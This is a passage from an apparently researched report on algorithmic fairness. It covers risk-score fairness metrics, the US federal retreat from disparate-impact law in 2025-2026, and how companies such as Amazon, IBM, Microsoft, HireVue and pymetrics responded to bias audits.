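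The most ambitious change is to the policy that the score is used to carry out. Green distinguishes upstream reforms, which reduce the differences between groups before a decision is made, from downstream reforms, which reduce the harm to people who score badly. The county could invest in the neighbourhoods where risk is highest, or offer people with high scores a lift to court instead of jailing them. The first reform would make the conflict between fairness metrics less troubling by narrowing the gap in base rates, and the second would do so by making a high score less harmful. Similarly, a welfare agency might do better to pay for more places than for a more accurate way to ration them. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that this is true under certain conditions.

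Critics disagree about how far to go. Narayanan wants to redesign the organisations that use algorithms, and looks for reforms that go further than adjusting a model but stop short of refusing to build it. Green still expects some algorithms to promote justice if policymakers choose the right use for them. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers call for more accountability in AI systems*, an early AI Now report recommended that core public agencies stop using systems whose workings nobody can inspect, but also said such systems should be open to public audit. Abolitionists would end some uses, such as crime prediction, however accurate or even-handed the software became, and many also want to shrink the police forces and jails it serves.

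### Measurement as a tool for reform

Abebe and colleagues agree that technology alone cannot cure injustice, but argue that computing research can still serve people who want fundamental change. Abebe also co-wrote with Kasy the paper on inequality, so the two sides overlap.

Research can diagnose a problem, as *Gender Shades* did, without claiming to solve it. It can also force officials to be precise. At a bail hearing, the legal question is whether a defendant will flee or commit violence before trial. Some risk scores instead predict any missed court date, and many people miss court because they have no transport or mistake the time. Once a developer writes down what the score predicts, defence lawyers can challenge the mismatch. The other two roles that Abebe and colleagues describe are "rebuttal" and "synecdoche". The proofs that no score can satisfy every fairness metric are a kind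 of rebuttal, because they show the limits of what technology can do. A news story about a biased risk score can act as synecdoche, in which one part stands for the whole, by renewing interest in unequal jailing.

Abebe and colleagues warn against confusing diagnosis with treatment, since Americans have long known the extent of homelessness and mass incarceration without agreeing to end them. They also fear that a diagnostic measure will become a target, as the four-fifths rule has for some employers. Their reply therefore works best when a campaign or a regulator is ready to use the findings.

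A blunter reply is that structural reform leaves today's applicants unprotected, since a plan to improve schools over twenty years does not help someone whom a biased model rejects this week. Narayanan has heard fairness researchers say that changing public opinion takes too long and that marginalised communities have suffered discrimination for long enough. He thinks it is poor strategy to proceed without public support, because measures that redistribute opportunities will then meet fierce resistance. But in testing, correcting the health-care score removed most of the measured disparity without wider reform of American medicine.

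This objection is much weaker against quick changes, such as dropping a system or adding an appeal. Their effect depends on what replaces the software. If the police stop using face recognition and make fewer identifications, fewer people face a false match. If an employer drops a screening model, someone still has to choose among the applicants, and the résumé experiments suggest that recruiters will often discriminate too.

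## The case against treating group disparities as proof of bias

Structural critics say audits require too little of institutions. Other critics think many audits test for the wrong thing, because a rule that treats everyone alike can still produce a gap between groups. This argument has a statistical form, made mainly by researchers who want fairer algorithms, and a legal form, which the US government adopted in 2025. Both start from the idea that a disparity does not prove unfairness, but lead to different advice.

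### One threshold, different error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, begin with how a decision-maker should use an estimate of risk. Jailing a defendant before trial has a cost, and it prevents a crime only if the defendant would otherwise have committed one. It therefore makes sense to jail someone only when:

risk of a crime ≥ cost of jailing the person ÷ benefit of preventing the crime

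If preventing a crime does twice as much good as jailing someone does harm, the threshold for jailing a person is a 50% chance that they will commit a crime. A court that applies this threshold to everyone holds them all to the same standard, but its error rates will usually differ between groups.

The same thing happens in lending. Suppose a lender receives 1,200 applications from each of two groups and can estimate risk accurately. Low-risk applicants have a 10% chance of defaulting and high-risk applicants a 50% chance. The lender rejects everyone whose risk is above 30%:

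| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk applicants (approved) | 1,000 | 750 |
| High-risk applicants (rejected) | 200 | 450 |
| Applicants who would repay | 1,000 | 900 |
| Applicants who would repay but are rejected | 100 | 225 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 25% |

The lender treated equally risky people identically, but the second group's false positive rate is two and a half times as high because that group has more high-risk applicants.

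To equalise the two rates at 19%, the lender would have to reject 100 low-risk applicants from the first group, 90 of whom would have repaid, and lend to 108 high-risk applicants from the second, 54 of whom would default. The other 54 would benefit from their loans. But a threshold of 30% makes sense for borrowers only if a default harms them more than twice as much as a repaid loan helps them, so the second group would also lose on balance.

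Whether a rule holds everyone to the same standard depends on how it treats people at the margin, close to the threshold, but an error rate also counts people far from it. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

In an expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) give an example based on a survey of about 15,000 American adults. If doctors screened everyone with at least a 1.5% risk of diabetes, they would test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans. They could test 75% of each group by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for White Americans, but some Asian Americans would then miss a useful test and some White Americans would have a pointless one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also proved that, for almost any set of risk distributions, no policy that makes the best choice for each person will produce equal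 selection rates or equal false positive rates.

The argument is more contentious when applied to COMPAS. In the Broward County data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that the right threshold for detention is a 25% risk of such an arrest. Equalising false positive rates would then require thresholds of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for White defendants. (The paper swaps these two figures, contradicting its own explanation.) The court would jail White defendants who posed little danger and release some riskier Black defendants, whose victims might well be Black too.

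This is also why Corbett-Davies and Goel see less of a dilemma in the proofs that fairness metrics conflict. They think the proofs mostly show conflicts between flawed metrics.

### Metrics that reward the wrong change

A false positive rate can improve when a group's situation gets worse. Suppose a court wrongly jails 100 of the 400 Black defendants who would not reoffend, a rate of 25%. Police then arrest another 100 Black people for minor drug offences, none of whom would reoffend, and the court releases them all. The rate falls to 20%, although the court still jails the same 100 people and the police have arrested 100 more.

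Making predictions less accurate can also equalize error rates. Hardt and colleagues had hoped that requiring equal error rates would encourage companies to collect better data on the group with more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that the Broward County predictions were already slightly more accurate for Black defendants than for White ones. They made the predictions for Black defendants steadily worse by lumping high-risk and low-risk people together. The false positive rates became equal only when those predictions were barely better than chance.

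Corbett-Davies and colleagues also tested the idea on a care programme with about 1,000 places, using synthetic records modelled on the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Choosing the patients most likely to have high costs enrolled 205 Black patients. Requiring the programme to miss the same share of high-cost patients in each group cut that number to 113 and slightly reduced the total number of high-cost patients reached. The effect depends on the population, though, and among women aged 25 to 34 the same requirement increased the number of Black patients enrolled.

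A disparity can still reflect bias. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that a score can also discriminate when it is calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. A bank could judge applicants only by the average default rate in their neighbourhood and ignore their income and credit history. If Black and White residents of each neighbourhood defaulted equally often, the scores would be calibrated, yet the bank could turn away creditworthy Black applicants from poorer areas. To detect this, an auditor would have to ask what information the bank had left out.

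### Is the measured risk real?

The case for a single threshold depends on the data measuring risk accurately. Corbett-Davies and Goel call errors in the recorded outcome perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. Black and Hispanic people who commit drug offences are substantially more likely to be arrested than White people who do, so a model trained on drug arrests will overstate their risk. Arrests for violence seem more reliable, because their racial pattern matches what victims report. The argument is fairly strong for models that predict loan defaults or diabetes, but weak for models trained on drug arrests or prejudiced managers' ratings.

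Even accurate data may reflect past injustice. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that differences in reoffending result from social and economic discrimination, but think it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for measuring them correctly. They would rather policymakers reduce the differences directly. Green objects that a court using a perfect score would still punish people for conditions that injustice created. His objection concerns what courts owe to disadvantaged groups, which better statistics cannot settle.

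Corbett-Davies and Goel also allow exceptions to the single threshold. The threshold is based on the assumption that mistakes harm everyone equally, but jailing a single parent may do more harm than jailing someone without children. A bank might also set different standards for different groups to spread wealth more evenly in the long run. They argue that policymakers should make such choices openly and weigh the consequences, rather than hide them in a formula.

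### The federal retreat from disparate impact

President Trump took a much broader position in Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), signed on 23 April 2025. It committed the government "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible. Trump argued that the doctrine all but forces businesses to consider race and balance their results to avoid lawsuits. He told every agency to give disparate-impact cases low priority, review pending ones and reconsider existing court settlements. He also asked the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides similar state laws.

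An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but agencies can change their regulations and choose which cases to bring. The Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) dropped the disparate impact theory in response to the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the law against discrimination in federally funded programmes. The Education Department rescinded its own rule in July 2026, according to ABC News's *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

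The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau went further in lending. In April 2026, it published a final rule, effective 21 July, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact when it supervised lenders and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* objects that the bureau has abandoned 50 years of consistent interpretation.

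The change matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out. The Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015 but warned that a statistical gap alone should not be enough. Trump told the housing secretary to review pending cases, but an agency cannot overturn the Court's ruling.

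In employment, the main document is the Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion on Title VII. The office concluded that disparate impact can be used only to uncover likely intentional discrimination. Under the opinion, an employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and the office presumes that aptitude tests and similar requirements are related to the job. The person suing must prove that a particular practice caused the gap and identify an alternative that works equally well, including on cost, and has a smaller disparate impact.

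The EEOC has continued in the same direction. In October 2026 it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). In December it dropped a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of companies report their workforce demographics (Associated Press, 2026, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement*).

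### What disparate-impact law requires

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, replied in *Trump's Executive Order* that the president had fundamentally misunderstood the law. Under Title VII, a disparity is only the first step in a case, because the employer can still defend the practice as a business necessity. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the test for any screening tool is whether it measures what the job requires.

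Corbett-Davies and Goel describe the law in much the same way. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma, which excluded many Black workers and had little to do with the jobs. The disparity would have been lawful if the work had required a diploma. Someone can therefore fully accept the statistical argument and still support disparate-impact law.

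The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the defence is too burdensome to be of much use. The 1978 guidelines list 34 essential items that an employer must document for one common type of study linking a test to job performance. The office argues that employers will balance their results by race to avoid this work. Many developers of hiring software now design their models to pass the four-fifths rule, which gives that claim some support.

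But the proposed remedy would protect bad tests as well as good ones. The office lists high school graduation requirements among the practices it presumes to be job-related, although the Court rejected one such requirement in *Griggs*. The office explains that case by citing signs of deliberate discrimination at the company, which had segregated its workforce and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. A vendor selling a useless personality test today would probably leave no such evidence.

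### Is mitigation itself discrimination?

The claim that adjusting a model by race is discrimination draws on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam because White firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. On this reasoning, a company that retrains a model because too few Black applicants pass does what New Haven did.

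The objection is strongest against separate thresholds and weaker against constraints and reweighting, which use race only to build the model. In a search for a less discriminatory alternative, every candidate model can ignore race, and the developer looks at results by race only to choose between them. The Office of Legal Counsel would still object if the purpose was to change the racial balance, because it regards even a race-neutral step taken for that purpose as intentional discrimination against the group that loses.

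Defenders of such searches can reply that no applicant's race affects the decision about that applicant. *Ricci* also involved people who had already studied for and taken an exam. The Court said there that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A developer who compares models before scoring any applicants is closer to an employer designing a test. However, the Court left open whether the Constitution sets stricter limits.

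The office's own position is also hard to apply. An employer may be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity, yet may be discriminating if it adopts that alternative to shrink the disparity. "Equally effective" is a demanding standard. An employer choosing between models like A and B in the earlier lending example could argue that B is less effective because it makes four more mistakes, and keep A.

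The statistical critics disagree with the government on this point, because they think ignoring race or sex can itself be unfair. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that because COMPAS overstates women's risk, a court that applied the same cut-off to both sexes would hold women to a stricter standard. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and its supreme court has accepted this on grounds of accuracy.

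### Which audits would survive

If courts adopted the government's view, an audit that reported only impact ratios would lose most of its purpose under federal law. An employer with a low ratio would no longer have to produce a detailed study of its test, and lenders outside the mortgage market would have less reason to search for fairer models. Impact ratios would still have some use, because the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as evidence of a pattern of intentional discrimination. Its opinion also leaves out age discrimination, so audits comparing older and younger applicants would keep more of their legal force.

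Matched-application tests could still be used, since they measure unequal treatment directly. They would also protect White applicants. Several of the language models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured candidates with Black-sounding names, and an employer that relied on one could face a disparate-treatment claim.

The statistical critics would also keep audits that look for unequal thresholds. A common method, the outcome test, compares how often decisions succeed in each group, but it can suggest bias even when the threshold is the same for everyone. If police find contraband on 60% of the White drivers they search and 40% of the Black drivers, the test suggests that they search Black drivers on weaker evidence. The same gap could arise if officers searched everyone with at least a 20% chance of carrying contraband, and the White drivers above that line were more likely to have it.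 Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, devised a test that estimates each group's threshold and distribution of risk. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the outcome test can mislead in practice.

Accepting this argument would not rule out audits of what a model predicts, either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that the health-care algorithm predicted the wrong outcome. Although the evidence was a disparity, it was between Black and White patients with the same score, so differences in overall risk could not explain it.

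Employers may measure disparities less. A company that finds a racial gap and retrains its model creates a record that someone could use to accuse it of discrimination. Bloomberg Government reported that the June opinion complicates decisions about whether to keep testing. But the opinion does not stop individuals from bringing disparate-impact claims, as Zheliabovskii (2026) explains in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. A company that stops testing could therefore still be sued over a gap it never measured.

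## Do companies change their products when bias is exposed?

The four views disagree first about what companies do when someone shows that their products treat groups differently. Publicity may be enough if exposure usually leads to a repair, but the case for compulsion is much stronger if companies mostly argue or advertise. Companies have responded in at least five ways: repairing the product, disputing the finding, hiring their own auditor, ending sales to certain customers, or acting against the critic. The best-documented cases are famous ones, so they are a poor guide to how often companies choose each response.

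### Repair

The best evidence of repair comes from a re-test of the products in *Gender Shades*. In December 2017, two months before publishing their results, Buolamwini and Gebru sent them to IBM, Microsoft and Face++ to give the companies time to respond, as security researchers do when they find a software flaw. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the three companies' then-current products in August 2018. They also tested products from Amazon, which was promoting face recognition to police, and Kairos, a small firm whose founder had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*.

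All three original companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the group with the most errors and the group with the fewest had shrunk at all three:

| Company | Gap in May 2017 (points) | Gap in August 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
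| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |

Amazon's product mislabelled 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.50%, but neither mislabelled any lighter-skinned men. The overall accuracy of the three repaired products also rose by 5.72 to 8.3 points. Makers of risk scores face a conflict between metrics when base rates differ, but these companies could shrink the gap simply by making fewer mistakes.

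Comparing the named companies with Amazon and Kairos doesn't show that naming a company makes it improve, because nobody tested Amazon's and Kairos's products in 2017. Those two may have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point. IBM moved so quickly that it may already have been working on its new version before it was named. Buolamwini was also assessing the effect of her own study, although anyone with the photographs could repeat the measurements.

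The measured improvement also depends on how errors are counted. IBM replicated the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. IBM counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence, while Raji and Buolamwini used whichever label the software rated more likely, at any confidence level.

The companies never received the photographs, but *Gender Shades* explained how to rebuild the collection, so a company could have tuned its product to similar pictures. A product that gets better at labelling sex also may not get better at identifying people. NIST's 2019 tests of 189 face recognition algorithms found errors up to 100 times as common for some groups. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, false positive rates were higher for Asian and African American faces, and often highest for African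 American women.

Some algorithms did far better than others in the NIST tests. Several from Asian developers did not have higher error rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter. NIST still tests new algorithms and publishes their error rates by demographic group, but a police force may be using software it bought years ago.

Fixing bias can also create a new problem. To diversify its training data, IBM assembled a collection called Diversity in Faces from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the people in them had never agreed to help train face recognition. The collection is a real example of what worried Powles and Nissenbaum, that fixing bias feeds the growth of surveillance.

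### Rebuttal

Amazon rejected the findings of the re-test. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, argued in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that Raji and Buolamwini had tested the wrong task. Rekognition, Amazon's face software, does both face analysis and face recognition. The re-test covered only face analysis, while police use face recognition to identify suspects. Northpointe had likewise told ProPublica that it was using the wrong metric.

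Wood also objected that the researchers had not stated their confidence threshold and that they had tested a version Amazon had since replaced. Amazon recommended that police use a 99% threshold. It had run its own test of sex labelling on more than 12,000 photographs, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. When it compared parliamentary portraits with a collection of a million images at the 99% threshold, it got no false matches.

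The objection about the task is partly right, because a test of sex labelling does not measure a false match rate. But sex labelling and face matching are related. According to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, Buolamwini replied that both kinds of software first have to find a face in the picture, and that they have often failed to find darker ones. Her own re-test left out photographs in which the software found no face, so it may have understated the problem. Buolamwini also said that police can use a guess about sex to narrow a search.

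*Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019) gave Congress an example of how police might use such labels. Reporters had found that IBM used New York police footage to develop a tool for searching video by hair colour, skin tone and facial hair. A more accurate tool of that kind would make racial profiling easier.

Other researchers took her side in an open letter that asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. The first signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon. According to VentureBeat, they argued that developers can use the same data to train both kinds of software, so bias in one is a reason to worry about the other.

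Amazon's own test does not settle the dispute. Wood did not give error rates for each group. He also did not report how many true matches the software missed, which matters because a threshold high enough to prevent false matches may also reject many true ones. Buolamwini objected that outsiders knew too little about the photographs to judge the result. Wood explained that NIST could not test Rekognition in the usual way because the system runs only on Amazon's servers. At the time, therefore, there was no neutral test that both sides accepted.

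Wood's point about thresholds is sound in principle, but Amazon had given police inconsistent advice. *About-Face*, by the American watchdog group the Project On Government Oversight, traces the changes. An early Amazon blog post about police work used a threshold of 85%. In 2018 the ACLU compared photographs of members of Congress with a database of mugshots and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should use at least 95%, and raised the figure to 99% the same day.

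The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, then told reporters that it set no threshold. Amazon had helped the office design its system, which returned the five closest faces however poor the match. At least four of those five must be the wrong person, unless the database holds several pictures of the right one. An Amazon spokesman defended the office as "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads", and Wood pointed out that officers reviewed every lead. Amazon later went back to recommending a 99% threshold. Amazon's best argument against the re-test therefore depended on a threshold that at least one of its police customers did not use.

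Buolamwini also asked how many customers had moved to the new version. An update reduces errors only for customers who install it. For example, if an update cut a group's error rate from 35% to 5% but only a fifth of customers installed it, the group's average error rate would fall only to 29%, assuming all customers used the software equally.

### Commissioned audit

HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants through video interviews, and its customers have included Walmart and Goldman Sachs. After critics accused the software of bias, the company hired ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's auditing firm. In January 2021, HireVue announced that the auditors had found the software's predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

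ORCAA had examined only one use of the software, a hiring test for people early in their careers. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, the auditors interviewed HireVue's staff and customers, job candidates and fairness experts, and identified concerns for the company to address. They did not examine the code or the data HireVue used to train its models. Interviews can reveal problems that no fairness metric covers, but they cannot confirm that the software scores different groups alike.

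HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, replied that the company had not limited the auditors' access and that ORCAA itself had asked to concentrate on one use. HireVue had also published the report, which few companies do, and its press release mentioned the narrow scope. O'Neil said she could not comment. The company's defence of the audit is reasonable, but the line it chose to quote does not say that the audit covered only one use. Liz O'Sullivan, whose own firm sells software for monitoring bias, accused HireVue of "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field" by turning a thoughtful analysis into marketing.

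HireVue did make one substantial change when it stopped analysing applicants' faces. It began doing this in 2020, after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission but before the company announced the audit. The case is therefore better evidence that outside pressure works than that company-commissioned audits do.

### Withdrawal

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies restricted sales of face recognition to police. IBM's chief executive told Congress that the company was giving up the technology. Days later, Amazon announced a one-year pause and said it hoped Congress would use the time to pass "appropriate rules" (Fortune, 2020). Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology.

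More than two years had passed since *Gender Shades*. Amazon shareholders had cited the study when they asked the company to stop selling to police, so it probably helped build the pressure. But the timing suggests that the companies would not have acted without the protests.

IBM went furthest, closing the service that let other developers use its face software. But its promise covered only "general purpose" products, and in 2023 it took a contract to build a biometric system for the British government that would include face matching.

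In May 2021, Amazon indefinitely extended its pause on police use of Rekognition's face recognition, without explaining why. In January 2024, reporters found Rekognition in a Justice Department list of AI projects. The FBI planned to use it to search images for items such as weapons and explosives. The entry did not mention face recognition, and the FBI declined to comment. Amazon told Computer Weekly that nothing in the list broke its promise, because the pause applied only to police departments comparing faces in criminal investigations (*Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*). The original announcement had referred simply to police use. The phrase about criminal investigations first appears in archived copies of Amazon's terms from 26 June 2020, sixteen days after the announcement.

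A former employee has also accused Amazon of selling the technology to British police. Amazon denied breaking its promise, and the former employee's documents were still unverified when Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* described them in 2024. Both episodes show how hard it is for outsiders to check a voluntary promise when the company defines its terms, though neither proves a breach.

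Microsoft has made the clearest changes to what it sells and to whom. Since June 2022, new customers have had to apply before using its software to identify people, and existing customers had a year to get approval (*Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition*, 2022). Microsoft also withdrew the features that guessed people's emotions, age and sex. *Gender Shades* had tested the feature that guessed sex.

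In May 2024 Microsoft barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition, as reported in PYMNTS's *Microsoft Bans Police Use of AI Service for Facial Recognition*. The service's rules also forbid police anywhere from using it to identify people in real time with body-worn or dashboard cameras. Microsoft had already refused a Californian police department that wanted to do this, according to Biometric Update. These restrictions go well beyond improving a benchmark score, though Microsoft itself decides which customers qualify.

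Congress has still not passed the federal law that Amazon and Microsoft said they wanted. In *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, Kimery (2026) reported in September that members of Congress had reintroduced a bill that would require federal biometric systems to have explicit authorisation from Congress.

The withdrawals may have made little difference to policing. Pisani reported for the Associated Press in 2021 that most police departments were buying face recognition from lesser-known firms.

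### Action against the critic

Timnit Gebru joined Google after *Gender Shades* and co-led its Ethical AI team. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, which Google was developing. The risks included the energy the models use and the biases they absorb from text on the web. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She offered to remove her name if the company met certain conditions, such as telling her who had reviewed the paper, and said that otherwise she would arrange a date to leave.

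In December 2020, while Gebru was on holiday, Google told her it was accepting her resignation immediately. She says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI research, said that the paper had ignored relevant work on saving energy and reducing bias, that she had submitted it for review only a day before it was due, and that Google was respecting her decision to leave. Even on Google's account, the company ended her employment before she had set a date to leave. Two months later it fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

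The dispute shows the weakness of relying on internal critics, whom the company can dismiss. But it was about a research paper rather than an audit of a particular product, so it isn't evidence that Google would have refused to fix a measured flaw.

Companies can also close the teams that look for bias. In 2021 Twitter's machine-learning ethics team published evidence that the site's automatic photo cropping favoured White people and women, and the company largely stopped using it. Twitter cut most of that team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft laid off one of its ethics teams in early 2023, and Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later that year. Microsoft kept other staff who worked on responsible AI, and Meta moved most of its team to other groups, so we can't tell from these closures how much work on bias stopped.

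### What data would settle the matter

The re-test shows that three companies improved on a benchmark after a public audit, but not that the audit caused the improvement. A stronger study would test a dozen vendors, publish the names of a randomly chosen half, and test all of them again a year later on new photographs. If the named companies improved more, publicity would be the likely reason. The drawback is that the unnamed companies could not learn their results until the second test, and their products might be doing harm in the meantime.

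To find out whether exposure changes how companies sell their products, researchers would need contracts and customer lists from before and after an audit. They would also need to know which version each customer runs and at what threshold. For police face recognition, the most useful record would show, for every search, the software version, the confidence score, the race and sex of the person the software picked out, whether officers arrested that person, and whether that was the right person.

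## Do technical corrections hold up in use?

A developer can correct a model, test it carefully and still get unequal results when people apply. Changing the health-care score's target, for example, removed most of its measured disparity, but the manufacturer tested the new version on stored records. Evidence from systems in use is scarcer because it depends on data that vendors, employers and city governments seldom release. Results also depend on how developers use the tools they have.

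### How developers use fairness toolkits

For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 people who develop, deploy or evaluate machine-learning models in fields such as health care and finance. Eleven had already used Fairlearn and nine had used AI Fairness 360. Participants who knew a toolkit worked through one modelling task and explained their choices. Newcomers did the same, then took a tutorial on a toolkit and did a second task, so the researchers could compare each newcomer's approach before and after the tutorial.

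The toolkits made participants more aware of fairness metrics and mitigation methods, and more likely to use them. They did not change how much participants thought about other harms, or about whether the system should be built at all. This is some evidence against the fear that work on bias crowds out larger questions, at least for individual developers. But Balayn and colleagues also found that toolkits can foster a "checkbox culture", in which a developer runs a metric, gets an acceptable number and doesn't ask what the metric leaves out.

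People used the same toolkit in different ways, depending on their training, background and especially their organisation's incentives. Earlier interviews by Deng and colleagues found that developers recognised the limits of their knowledge and wanted help from experts in the field where the model would be used. Interview studies also found that developers often changed the problem to fit the software. For instance, a developer might convert a model's salary predictions to "above $50,000" or "below $50,000", because many fairness metrics expect a yes-or-no decision. The metric would then miss a gap between predictions of $60,000 for women and $90,000 for men.

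Participants in the study by Balayn and colleagues were unpaid volunteers, some recruited through the toolkits' own chat channels, so they probably cared more about fairness than most developers. They also took part in an exercise, where they described what they would do. The study shows that toolkits change what developers pay attention to, but it can't show whether the models those developers ship at work treat people more equally.

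### How pymetrics corrected its models

The best-documented correction in a commercial product comes from pymetrics, a vendor whose online games screen job applicants. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) compared an AI audit to the safety tests for a new car and said that it "proactively" debiased each of its algorithms. The company had already paid for an audit of that claim. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues published the audit in 2021 in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*.

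For each job, pymetrics put together three sets of people. The first was 50 to 100 of the employer's best current staff, who played pymetrics's games. The second was a sample of earlier players chosen to resemble likely applicants. A model learned to tell these two sets apart using 64 features of how people played, but not their race or sex. The third set, which the company called the bias group, typically held more than 10,000 earlier players who had stated their race and sex, with equal numbers from each demographic group.

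The software corrected for bias by trying different combinations of features to find a model that predicted well and had a small disparity in the bias group. A model passed if, at two different thresholds, the selection rate of the least recommended group was more than four-fifths that of the most recommended group. Pymetrics said it would not deploy a model if none met this standard.

Wilson and colleagues examined pymetrics' code in the summer of 2020 and found that it did what the company said. They also fed in manipulated data, as an employer that wanted a biased model might do by having one employee play the games 50 times and passing off the results as those of 50 people. The software either corrected the model or refused to approve it. The software did not prevent a staff member from skipping the test and uploading a biased model, but pymetrics required a checklist of over 100 questions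 and a review by a second data scientist.

The auditors took some steps to protect their independence. Pymetrics paid through a grant to their university, and they received all the money before they delivered their findings. They could publish bad results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. However, they had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. They also didn't examine whether the games predict job performance, and they had the underlying data for only one of the seven completed models they saw.

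The most important exclusion turned out to be testing after deployment. Wilson and colleagues warned that the bias group might not resemble the applicants for a particular job, which could make the test misleading. They were reassured by the company's statement that it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but they did not audit that process. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, reproduces the company's instructions for staff to run the test separately for every combination of position and location.

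A model could pass the first test and still fail with real applicants. Suppose that a model for a trading job favours people who take risks in the games, and that half of the Black players and half of the White players in the bias group do so. The impact ratio is then 1.0. If 70% of the White applicants take risks but only 50% of the Black applicants do, the ratio among applicants is 0.71. The code worked correctly, but on a bias group that did not represent the applicants.

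### What happened to real applicants

Bommasani and colleagues later obtained the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 3.4 million people and 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The pooled selection rates pass the four-fifths rule, as already described, but the results for separate positions look worse:

| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | Extra recommendations if those positions had matched the top group's rate |
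|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% | 11,513 |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 29,320 |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% | 647 |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% | 1,519 |

About 17% of computing and mathematical positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 3% of sales positions. When sex was considered alone, under 2% of positions showed adverse impact on women. But 44% of Black women's applications went to positions where Black women were recommended at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful combination of race and sex. This comparison is stricter because the benchmark is the highest rate among many small groups, but it covers the combinations that were excluded by agreement from the 2021 audit.

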